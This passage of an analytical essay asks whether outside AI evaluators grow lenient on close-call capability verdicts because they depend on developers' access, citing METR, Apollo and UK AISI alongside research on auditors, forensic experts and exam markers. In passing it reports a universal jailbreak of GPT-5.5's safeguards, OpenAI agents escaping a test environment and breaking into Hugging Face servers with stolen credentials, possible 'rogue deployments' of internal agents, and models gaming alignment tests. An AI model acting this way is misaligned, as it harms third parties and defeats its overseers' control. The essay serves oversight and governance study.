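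An organisation that wanted to alarm people about AI would probably have chosen the other headline, so METR's choice is good evidence against a simple bias towards alarm. However, this is METR's own account, and the headline it chose was also the more striking one. The choice is weaker evidence that METR stands up to developers, because no model's release depended on the study.

The *Notes* also describe METR's general policy of trying to give the most accurate description it can at every length, from one sentence to a full report. METR avoids chasing clicks at the expense of understanding, and aims to convince an informed sceptic rather than provoke strong emotions. It acknowledges that many readers took its time-horizon research to cover all kinds of work, when it meant software tasks that a computer can score, and wishes it had made this clearer in its blog post.

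This policy is harder to apply to a close call. In the programming study, METR had a measured slowdown to report, whatever its staff believed about AI. But deciding whether a model has crossed a fuzzy threshold takes judgment, and two careful people following the same policy could write opposite summaries.

### When mistakes stay hidden

The reputation argument works only if mistakes are discovered, and fuzzy thresholds make that less likely. If people can't agree on what counts as a "hardened" system, they may still disagree about an old verdict even after seeing what the model later did. Cotra thinks companies' current claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove.

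Even an exposed mistake may do an evaluator little damage in a close call, because it can truthfully say that informed people were divided at the time. Readers will forgive that far more easily than a knowing lie, so the threat of ruin behind the reputation argument applies mostly to clear cases. The earlier calculation treated the loss from exposure as fixed, but both the chance of exposure and the resulting loss probably fall as a threshold gets fuzzier. Economists have studied the same weakness in the reputations of credit raters.

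Fear of embarrassment should make evaluators somewhat stricter about released models, because users may expose a verdict that was too lenient. A false alarm is harder to expose, since the developer may have added safeguards and nobody can prove that an ability is absent. The same fear should make evaluators more lenient when they judge work inside a company from private evidence, because the developer can rebut a verdict that is too severe but has no reason to correct one that is too lenient.

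In its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR tried to make hidden evidence less of a problem by listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help competitors. Readers can use the list to identify which conclusions they can't check, but they still don't have the evidence needed to check them.

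Publishing more evidence helps when the developer allows it. METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face included an appendix on methods, but not the prompts or code. Cotra believes a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can.

Readers might also detect a lenient evaluator by looking at many verdicts together. Suppose a disinterested judge would say "crossed" in half of all close calls, while a lenient evaluator would say it in only 30%. If readers accept the usual 5% risk of a false accusation, they would need about 40 independent close calls for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. METR lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. At that rate, 40 reviews would take about eight years, even if the verdict in every review were a close call.

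### Predictions that differ

Concern for reputation is not enough to keep evaluators accurate on questions that nobody will ever check, so the view that their verdicts hold up also requires evaluators to care about being wrong even when nobody else will know. The predictions of this stronger version differ from those of the view that access makes evaluators more lenient in close calls, and from those of the view that evaluators lean towards alarm.

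| What to look at | Access softens close calls | Verdicts hold up | Evaluators lean towards alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in close calls | Mostly missed dangers | No consistent direction | Mostly false alarms |
| Verdicts as an access agreement nears renewal | Softer | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Verdicts once outsiders can see the evidence | Stricter | Unchanged | Milder |

Any count of mistakes should separate questions about released models from questions about private work, because different mistakes are discovered in each. Examining the timing of verdicts avoids this problem. If an evaluator becomes more lenient only in the months before a developer decides whether to renew its access, its donors or its beliefs about AI would not easily explain the change.

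The two main views also differ on how developers treat critics. If the reputation argument is right and developers need believable evaluators, they should invite back those that have embarrassed them. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and in October Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. That fits the argument, but a security flaw is easy to demonstrate, and the company benefits from learning about it. It would be much stronger evidence if Anthropic invited METR back after METR had publicly ruled, against the company's own judgment, that Anthropic had crossed a threshold.

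## The case that developers settle the close calls themselves

Some people think evaluators' leniency matters little because developers settle the close calls themselves. They argue that the developer writes the threshold, decides whether a model has crossed it, and chooses who tests the model, on which questions, for how long and with what right to publish. Even an evaluator with no wish to please anyone would have to work within those limits. If METR publicly ruled that Anthropic had crossed a threshold, Anthropic would still decide how to respond.

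### Writing the threshold and ruling on it

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol below its Critical threshold for cybersecurity largely because of the phrase "all severity levels", which OpenAI had written itself. A stricter outside tester might have found more flaws in the model's targets but could not have changed that wording.

Many other claims about risk are vaguer still, and Cotra points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. A model may also score well on alignment tests only because it learned to game them in training. If a company hasn't committed to a claim that evidence could contradict, an evaluator has little to overrule.

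METR's partial disagreement with Anthropic shows how limited an evaluator's verdict can be. METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, which covered the models the company had on July 15, and published its review on November 5, sixteen weeks after that date. METR thought these models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold, but Anthropic had already finished its assessment. Still, METR told the public something it would not otherwise have known, which people who think leniency is unimportant tend to undervalue. Legislators, customers and rival companies can act on an evaluator's verdict even when the developer does not.

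### Choosing the evaluator and the question

In September 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names the first four partners: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception, and Goodfire will help monitor and debug training. This work is useful, but none of the four assignments is to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Evaluators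 still test capabilities before releases, as METR and SecureBio did for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI describes that work as open-ended testing in which outside teams apply their own methods. But OpenAI decided which questions would get the deepest access.

Goodfire's role is the furthest from giving an independent verdict. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

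According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must also approve each embedded staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Transluce can request more access during its six weeks, which OpenAI can grant or decline. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

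Outside researchers made the same complaint to NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

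A developer can also choose which results to report. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, OpenAI said it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to judge what is relevant.

### When the test cannot be finished

In April 2026 UK AISI tested the safeguards meant to keep ordinary users from using GPT-5.5 for cyberattacks. These safeguards were important because UK AISI rated the model the most capable in the world at individual hacking tasks, and OpenAI was about to offer a version to the general public. In six hours of expert work, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that works for many different requests. OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem and that its own campaigns of outside testing had confirmed that the final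 version blocked every verified serious jailbreak. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI was unable to test that final version properly before OpenAI released the model.

UK AISI does not seem to have been lenient here, since it found a serious flaw and said what it had not been able to verify. But the public still had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards worked. Transformer accepts that GPT-5.5 may have been safe to release, but objects to a private company making the final decision about its own product.

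This case concerned safeguards, but the same could happen with a close call about capability. An evaluator that runs out of time, or never gets to test the right version, can honestly say only that it doesn't know. The developer's verdict is then the only one, and the model goes ahead unless the developer decides to stop it.

Apollo may end up in that position. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo says OpenAI narrowed its four-month pilot, and researchers at Nightingale think the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

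### Leaving in silence

In METR's pilot of February and March 2026, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and a good deal of private information, and METR wrote a private report for each. The companies then approved what private information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report on the industry. A company could withdraw without public notice before it gave that approval, so it could read METR's private findings about itself and then leave.

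Companies that leave silently can distort the public record even if every assessment is honest. Suppose METR assessed ten companies and had bad news for five. If three of those five left silently, readers would see two bad results out of seven instead of five out of ten. An industry-wide conclusion would also lack the evidence from the missing companies, which would probably be the most worrying.

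Outsiders cannot tell whether any company used the option to withdraw. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all stayed, so any missing company was probably not among the largest developers. The option also did not prevent an unwelcome result. METR concluded that companies' internal AI agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after reading their comments.

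The option may also have persuaded hesitant companies to take part, in which case the public learned more than it would have under stricter rules. But the option could still filter out the worst findings, and METR says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

### What an evaluator may publish

Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's conclusions in October, as Boero reported, but it kept the right to require redactions. The agreements OpenAI signed a month later also allow evaluators to publish, with their own limits.

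| Agreement | What the developer may have removed | What the evaluator may say about it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR, October | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended significantly on it |
| OpenAI and Apollo, November | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions | How redactions affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
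| OpenAI and Transluce, November | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models may appear | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |

Apollo's terms let OpenAI request redactions of confidential material, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". This protects against the crudest kind of censorship. It does less in practice than it seems to, because a damaging finding from inside a company nearly always relies on confidential evidence, which gives the company another reason to remove it. The terms that METR and Transluce describe depend on whether information is public, so favourable and unfavourable findings are equally open to redaction.

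Apollo can also publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to describe the restrictions on it "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the arrangement.

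Transluce will study at least one of OpenAI's internal-only models, but it can publish results only about released models. This restriction covers the questions that outsiders are least able to check later. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes over access and redactions. The committee is independent of OpenAI's executives but is still part of OpenAI's governance.

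A company's formal rights to remove material poorly predict how much it removes. Under older terms, Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted any part of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It removed nothing, and METR changed no conclusions. Under newer terms, Anthropic had no veto over a later review, but it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative about AI's effect on the company's research. The reviews' different subjects and depth of access probably explain much of this. The earlier review relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, while the later one drew on extensive private data, so Anthropic had far more to protect.

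METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions in that later assessment, but some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted kept secret. Readers of METR's list of missing evidence can't tell whether that evidence would have made the verdict more or less convincing. That may not matter much in a clear case, where the remaining evidence can settle the question, but in a close call the missing evidence might decide the verdict.

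### The OpenAI dismissals

Developers can also punish their own employees for how they deal with evaluators. On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The three were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Sinkewicz (2026) relayed the allegation in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*.

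Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in which its AI agents escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. Korbak said "talking to METR" was his job and OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers' open letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

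OpenAI gave a different account. It said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", called this a breach of trust, and denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule for the sake of safety.

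*Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) reports that the researchers warned the dismissals could have a "chilling" effect on colleagues. Such an effect could make evaluations worse without making any evaluator more lenient. Von Arx says that employees help outside researchers see what they are missing. If staff become afraid to say more than a policy clearly allows, an evaluator will miss things that nobody has redacted. That would be true even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals.

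The Hugging Face incident is only weak evidence that OpenAI punishes evaluators. METR published a detailed report on it in late August, and in November OpenAI announced plans for two more assessments with METR.

### Why developers want this control

Developers have reasons for keeping control that are unrelated to hiding bad news. Anthropic cites concerns about misuse and commercial secrecy, which are reasonable, particularly for automated AI research. A full account of how Anthropic speeds up its work might help competitors do the same, and people who worry about the pace of AI are unlikely to want that.

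Security is another reason, since an evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed two of its own security incidents from that year. In March, attackers stole a key to publicly available models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

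These incidents help explain why a developer would want evaluators to work in its offices and on its equipment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that embedding evaluators can provide both deeper access and stronger security. But security on the premises doesn't justify stopping evaluators from publishing an overall conclusion about an internal model. A developer would need another reason, such as the commercial value of keeping the model's abilities secret.

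Outsiders usually can't tell whether a particular redaction protects a secret or the company's reputation, because they can't see the redacted text. They could learn more if an independent reader with full access counted how often the company removed favourable and unfavourable evidence of similar sensitivity. If it removed unfavourable evidence much more often, secrecy would not explain the difference.

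### A lenient record without a lenient evaluator

Honest evaluators disagree about how much evidence it takes to say that a model has crossed a threshold. A developer can exploit this by hiring the evaluators who require the most evidence, much as companies issuing bonds can shop around for a good credit rating.

Suppose that five evaluators have no fear of losing access, and say "crossed" when they think the probability is above 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 respectively. In the 60 hypothetical fuzzy cases used earlier, with probabilities spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8, they would say "crossed" 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 times, an average of 30. If the developer hires only the last two, the average falls to 15. All five would agree in the clear cases.

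So the developer's choice of evaluators alone can produce a record that is accurate in clear cases and lenient in close ones, the same pattern that dependence on access would produce. The developer needn't know any evaluator's standard of proof in advance, or even intend to get fewer unfavourable verdicts. It might rehire the evaluators whose last reports seemed sensible to it.

Following individual evaluators over time helps tell the two explanations apart. An evaluator biased by its need for access should become stricter once that access is secure, or when it tests an open-weight model. An evaluator that a developer selected for its high standard of proof would apply the same standard throughout. If developers select evaluators this way, strict evaluators would receive fewer invitations and, given the same evidence, those left out would judge more strictly than those chosen.

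Silent exits and narrow scopes would instead leave gaps in the record, such as companies missing from a report or important questions that nobody outside had examined. The published verdicts could still all be correct.

The evidence that developers choose the scope of evaluations is much stronger than the evidence that they choose lenient evaluators. OpenAI's November agreements set out which models and staff each evaluator can access and which questions it can examine. But Mowshowitz, who criticises those limits, considers all four partners good choices. A developer looking for an easy verdict would also have had little reason to pick METR so soon after its report on the Hugging Face incident. To test properly whether developers choose lenient evaluators, outsiders would need to know which evaluators a developer turned down as well as which it hired.

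This view also weakens as developers give up control. If a company can veto a report, the evaluator's leniency may make little difference to what the public reads. Once the evaluator is free to publish its main conclusions, as METR was in October, its judgment matters much more, particularly when readers can't see the evidence themselves.

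## Whether vague standards make dependent judges more lenient

When an evaluator can publish its main conclusions, readers need to know whether its dependence on access has biased those conclusions. People who think this dependence makes evaluators more lenient in close cases expect to see leniency mainly where a threshold is fuzzy, while people who trust evaluators expect no consistent bias. The most useful experiments on this question involve accountants, schoolteachers and psychologists who testify in court, all of whom apply standards that leave room for judgment.

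An ideal experiment would vary both how much judges depend on the party they judge and how vague the standard is. If vagueness matters, dependence should increase leniency more under a vague standard than under a clear one. Few studies vary both, and a study that varies only one can look more conclusive than it is.

### Auditors and the side that hired them

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave five hypothetical cases to 139 professional auditors at one of America's four largest accounting firms. Each case depended on a question that accounting rules did not clearly settle, such as when to record revenue. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Those in the external auditor role approved the company's accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21%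 for those working for the investor.

That effect is modest, but the auditors never met a client and did not have to defend their answers. They also had reason to be careful, because they had all recently left Arthur Andersen, which closed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". Having some auditors work out their own figure before judging the company's made no detectable difference. An AI evaluator that reviews a developer's risk report may therefore gain little protection from forming its own view first.

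All five cases were unclear, so the experiment shows that the employer's identity matters under vague standards, but not whether it matters more than it would under clear ones.

Moore and colleagues then tested whether people could drop the bias when paid to do so. They recruited 112 members of the public, mostly young adults, and put them in groups of four, with a buyer and a seller of a fictional company and an agent for each. After advising their own side, the agents each gave the experimenters a private valuation. They earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of the $14 million that a panel of professors had settled on. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

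Some of these agents received a flat fee, some earned more when their side got a better price, and some could win up to $10 of "future business" if their client chose to award it. This last arrangement is the closest to an evaluator's hope of another invitation. It affected what agents told their clients. Only 17% of the agents who could win future business endorsed the client's valuation unchanged, against about half of the others, and most of the changes they suggested pushed it further in the client's favour. But the type of pay made no significant difference to the agents' private valuations. Even agents on a flat fee favoured their side in these valuations, though they gained nothing by it.

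In another experiment of the same size, some agents never met their client, some sat beside the client, and some first spent a few minutes chatting about home towns and hobbies. Closeness made no significant difference either. But each experiment had only 56 agents across six groups, so both could easily have missed a moderate effect.

These results are evidence against blaming leniency on access alone. If working for one side is enough to bias a judgment, guaranteeing access would not remove the bias of an evaluator that still felt it was on the developer's team. But unlike METR, the agents began as advocates, and a few minutes of chat is a poor approximation of years of friendship.

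### Motivated reasoning

Because the agents' bias persisted in private, Moore and colleagues concluded that the agents believed their own figures. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means letting the conclusion one wants affect how one weighs the evidence. People who hope for a particular answer think of arguments for it first, and those arguments come to mind more easily afterwards. They also examine opposing evidence more critically. They may use only true facts and sound arguments, and never decide to mislead anyone.

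METR's time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol differed widely depending on whether cheating counted as failure, which shows how much room a vague standard can leave for judgment. An evaluator who hoped for a low number could sincerely find the case for counting cheating as failure more persuasive. METR had a usual practice to follow, which left less room for preference, but evaluators also make many choices that no usual practice covers.

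Knowing about the bias did not enable the agents to correct it. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000 on average, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls this kind of process "moral seduction", because professionals are often unaware of how much a conflict of interest has compromised them.

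This weakens the argument that evaluators' verdicts stay reliable because evaluators care about being right. It also means that the probability in the earlier calculation can shift. Suppose an evaluator has no conscious fear of losing access, but a wish to stay on good terms cuts the odds it gives to "crossed" by a third. It would then estimate a true probability of 0.55 as 0.45 and change its verdict, but a true probability of 0.98 would only drop to 0.97, too little to change the verdict. In the 60 hypothetical fuzzy cases, it would say "crossed" 20 times instead of 30, and it would still get every clear case right.

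### One phrase, two readings

A reward of $3 is a weak incentive to be accurate, and stronger pressure can make auditors strict. Hackenbrack and Nelson (1996), in *Auditors' Incentives and Their Application of Financial Accounting Standards*, gave experienced auditors a case that depended on whether an amount could be "reasonably estimated". Under one accounting standard, answering yes supported the aggressive method, which made the client's finances look better, while under another it supported the conservative method. The auditors had an incentive to let the client use the aggressive method, and the experiment varied how risky the client was for the auditor.

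The auditors allowed the aggressive method when the risk was moderate and insisted on the conservative method when it was high, and each time they interpreted the standard to justify their choice. The standard used the same phrase throughout, so their reading of it seems to have followed the conclusion they preferred. They may have believed their interpretations or merely found them convenient. The experiment did not test a clearer phrase for comparison.

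Evaluators could similarly stretch the phrase "many hardened real-world critical systems" in OpenAI's Critical threshold. But the auditors' behaviour under high risk also supports people who trust evaluators, because it suggests that a dependent judge with enough to lose from a mistake will interpret a vague standard strictly.

### When a precise rule is easier to exploit

Auditors' accounts of their work suggest that precise standards have a weakness too. Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002), in *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*, collected 515 cases from 253 auditors at one large firm. In each case, the auditor believed that a client was trying to manage its earnings, that is, to make profits look the way managers want through accounting choices.

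Nelson and colleagues found that auditors were less likely to demand a correction when the standard was vague and the client had not structured the transaction around it, or when the standard was precise and the client had structured the transaction to fit. A developer could do something similar with a precise capability threshold by tuning a model to score just below it.

The auditors demanded corrections more often from small clients. Dependence would produce this pattern, since large clients usually pay more, but large clients may also have better accountants and better arguments. The auditors recalled the cases from memory, and the cases included only attempts they had noticed.

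Fees offer a more direct measure of dependence. In *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies that paid their auditors more for other services were more likely to report profits very close to what the market expected. These companies also made larger discretionary accruals, the accounting entries that depend most on managers' judgment. Higher fees for the audit itself were associated with less of both. Since the client pays both kinds of fee, dependence on its money can't be the whole explanation. Higher audit fees may pay for more checking, and companies that buy a lot of other services from their auditors may differ in other ways.

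Some experiments have found that vague standards make people report finances less aggressively. Hunter, Rose and colleagues, in *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, describe one by Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in which people who prepare company accounts classified a lease. They were significantly less likely to choose the flattering treatment under a general principle than under a detailed rule. The proposed explanation is that a detailed rule gives people an excuse, while under a general principle they expect to have to defend their choice to auditors and regulators.

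Another experiment in that review, by Peytcheva (2018), used a picture that can look like a duck or a rabbit. Participants had a financial reason to say "rabbit" and received either detailed rules or a general principle for deciding. The type of guidance made no difference when the picture was fairly clear, but when it was ambiguous, fewer people gave the profitable answer under the general principle than under the detailed rules. This suggests that vague wording and ambiguous evidence, which can each make a threshold fuzzy, need not have the same effect.

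Hunter and colleagues ran their own lease experiment with 135 experienced preparers, more than half of them chief financial officers. The precise standard again led to more flattering accounts than the vague one when pay rewarded short-term results, but to less flattering accounts when pay rewarded long-term performance. The effect of vagueness therefore depended on the participants' pay incentives.

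These are the strongest findings against the idea that vague standards make judges more lenient, but most of the participants were preparing a company's accounts, not checking them. Their role was closer to that of a developer deciding whether its own model has crossed a threshold than to that of an outside evaluator such as METR. A vague threshold may well restrain a developer that expects someone to challenge its reading, but in AI the challenger is often an evaluator that needs the developer's permission to test its models again.

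### Two scales for the same offenders

A study of forensic experts comes closer to the ideal experiment. Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from their case files, leading some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes the deception. The experts took a free training course and returned three weeks later to score files at $100 each. A retired lawyer, posing as an attorney for one side or the other, met with them for 15 minutes. Only four experts guessed that they were being deceived.

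Every expert used two scales, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which requires a good deal of clinical judgment, and the more structured Static-99. On the psychopathy checklist, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored the same offenders about three points higher than those who thought they were working for the defense. Among all possible pairs of opposing experts, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29%. Ordinary error would produce a gap that large in fewer than 3%. Six points can matter, because an offender who scores 30 or more is usually considered dangerous.

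The Static-99 showed the same pattern to a lesser degree. The prosecution's score was more than two standard errors above the defence's in 18 to 20% of pairs, so even this structured scale left plenty of room for bias. Palo Alto University, in a discussion of training for such assessments, attributes the larger gap on the checklist to its reliance on clinical inference. That explanation is plausible and fits the concern about fuzzy thresholds. But the two scales also measure different things, so subjectivity may not account for all of the difference.

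In real trials, opposing experts could disagree simply because lawyers choose people who already lean their way. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, distinguish this from allegiance that develops after an expert is hired. Their experiment assigned sides at random, so it isolates the allegiance that develops after hiring. Experts may also select themselves. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists and found that those more opposed to the death penalty were more willing to work for the defence in capital cases. AI developers could likewise end up with sympathetic evaluators because others decline the work.

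The experiment can't separate the effects of the fee, the hope of more work, the lawyer's pep talk and the feeling of belonging to a team. It also had no neutral group, so although it measured the difference between the two sides, it can't show which side's judgments had shifted. Afterwards, the experts tended to think that other people were at risk of bias. Public-sector experts suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones.

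### Bias in the details but not the verdict

Allegiance can affect what experts emphasise without changing what they conclude. McAuliff and Arter (2016) asked 100 experts on suggestible witnesses to review a police interview with an alleged five-year-old victim. Some reviewed a version with highly suggestive questions, and others a sounder version with much less suggestive ones. Only those who reviewed the sounder version planned to stress points that helped the side that had hired them. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* quotes these results at length, but its headline reverses them.

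The experts' ratings of the child's accuracy and the interview's quality did not differ significantly by which side had hired them. McAuliff and Arter suspect that allegiance is common in practice because most real interviews are neither very good nor very bad, but they tested only two versions of the interview. Similarly, METR admits that it left out some weak, unflattering claims about developers but stands by its conclusions. A reader who looked only at verdicts would miss this kind of leniency.

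In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) designed a case to be a close call. They asked 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany to judge whether an allegation of child sexual abuse was credible. Some participants believed that the defence had engaged them, some the alleged victim's lawyer, and some the court. The court group was the neutral group that the American experiment lacked.

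On a scale from 0 to 100, participants using the standard German approach rated the allegation's credibility at 22 on average when working for the defence, 24 for the court and 28 for the victim's lawyer. The averages follow the expected order, but the differences between the three sides were not statistically significant across the whole experiment. The side participants worked for had a small but significant effect on which evidence they found most compelling, and those working for the defence gave more weight to evidence against the allegation. A structured method that made participants compare rival explanations in a table did not detectably reduce either kind of bias.

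The experiment found no biased verdicts in the sort of case where they should be easiest to find. This is evidence against such bias, but not strong evidence, because the experiment fell short of its planned 206 participants and the differences in ratings narrowly missed significance. Earlier attempts also had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert note that one team produced allegiance with letters from opposing lawyers, and another failed to do so with the same letters.

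Participants engaged by the defence also rated the case as easier than those engaged by the court did, by 13 points out of 100. This may be entirely because the defence's letter gave only one side of the story. Still, the result suggests that a judge who has heard mainly from one party may not recognise a close call. AI evaluators who get most of their information from a developer face a similar risk.

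### Teachers with nothing to gain

The clearest evidence of leniency near a cutoff comes from judges who did not depend on the people they judged. For many years, New York teachers marked their own schools' Regents exams, which pupils must pass to graduate from high school. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) examined about 1.6 million of these exams from New York City between 2004 and 2010. The main cutoffs were 55 and 65 out of 100. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to scores away from the cutoffs and used it to estimate how many pupils should have scored just below them.

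Far fewer pupils than expected scored just below the cutoff, and more than expected scored at or just above it. By this estimate, teachers had raised about 44% of the scores that would have fallen just short, or nearly 6% of all the exams. Andrews (2016), in an account of the research for Stanford's education school, reports that pupils taking the history exam were 14 times as likely to score 65 as 64.

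The teachers might have been protecting their schools or their pay, since officials judged schools partly on Regents results. Dee and colleagues therefore compared how often teachers raised near-miss scores when their schools were under less pressure and when they were under more.

| Comparison | Less pressure | More pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after two school accountability schemes | 60.0% | 42.4% |
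| Schools that had met or missed federal progress targets | 43.8% | 44.1% |
| Schools with a city grade of A or B, or of D or F | 42.1% | 43.4% |
| Schools without or with bonuses of up to $3,000 per staff member | 44.2% | 41.3% |

If self-interest were the cause, the right-hand column would be clearly higher, but it isn't. The bonus comparison is the most convincing because the city assigned schools to the scheme at random. Dee and colleagues conclude that the teachers mostly wanted to spare pupils the consequences of narrowly failing. Within a school, teachers were more likely to help well-behaved pupils, as you would expect if they acted out of sympathy. However, the researchers couldn't identify individual graders, and they acknowledge there may be a more specific cause.

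The pass mark was exactly 65, but teachers had discretion in marking essays and other open answers, where one more point could be enough to pass. They raised fewer scores, but still some, on a chemistry exam that was entirely multiple-choice. Replacing a fuzzy capability threshold with an exact number could have the same weakness, because someone still has to decide how to score the model's attempts.

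The practice nearly ended in 2011, after newspapers exposed it and the state banned schools from re-marking exams that had fallen just short. At one group of schools, the share of near-miss scores that teachers raised fell from 73% to 17%. A year later, teachers from other schools marked those schools' exams at central sites, and the share fell to almost zero. At schools that still marked their own exams, the share stayed at about 12%. Using outside markers removes both sympathy for particular pupils and any stake in the school's results, so this change alone can't show which mattered. The evidence for sympathy comes from the comparisons of pressure.

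### Telling sympathy from dependence

A lenient evaluator could be acting more from sympathy, like New York's teachers, than from fear, like an auditor who might lose a client. Its staff may like the people at a developer, share their worries about AI or believe they are trying hard to be safe. When a model seems just over a threshold, the staff may feel that a harsh verdict would punish a responsible company for a technicality.

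The New York results undermine the assumption that friendly judges would be generous everywhere. That assumption had made leniency confined to close calls look like a sign of dependence on access. Teachers' sympathy had most effect at the cutoff, where a point or two decided whether a pupil passed. Dee and colleagues' method can't detect generosity spread evenly over all scores, so the teachers may have been generous elsewhere too. But they were plainly more generous at the cutoff, and nothing they stood to lose seems to explain it. A cluster of favourable verdicts near a capability threshold would therefore not prove that a developer had captured its evaluators.

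To tell the two apart, researchers would have to change what the judge stands to lose without changing the relationship, as New York's bonus experiment did. One such test would be to make METR's access to Anthropic permanent while its staff kept their social ties there. The opposite test would be to keep METR's access revocable but send staff with no social ties to Anthropic. Motivated reasoning could blur either result for a while, because people who have sincerely come to believe a convenient reading of the evidence may keep believing it after it stops being convenient.

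## Credit ratings paid for by the issuer

In July 1974 Standard and Poor's (S&P), an American credit rating agency, began charging the companies whose bonds it rated instead of relying on fees from investors. It still assessed the same kinds of borrower, but a borrower who disliked its rating could now take the fee elsewhere. The switch came close to changing only what the rater stood to lose.

A rating agency estimates how likely a borrower is to repay a debt and publishes its opinion as a letter grade. AAA is the top grade, followed by AA, A and BBB, with plus and minus signs for finer steps. Grades of BBB− and above are "investment grade", and investors call the rest "junk".

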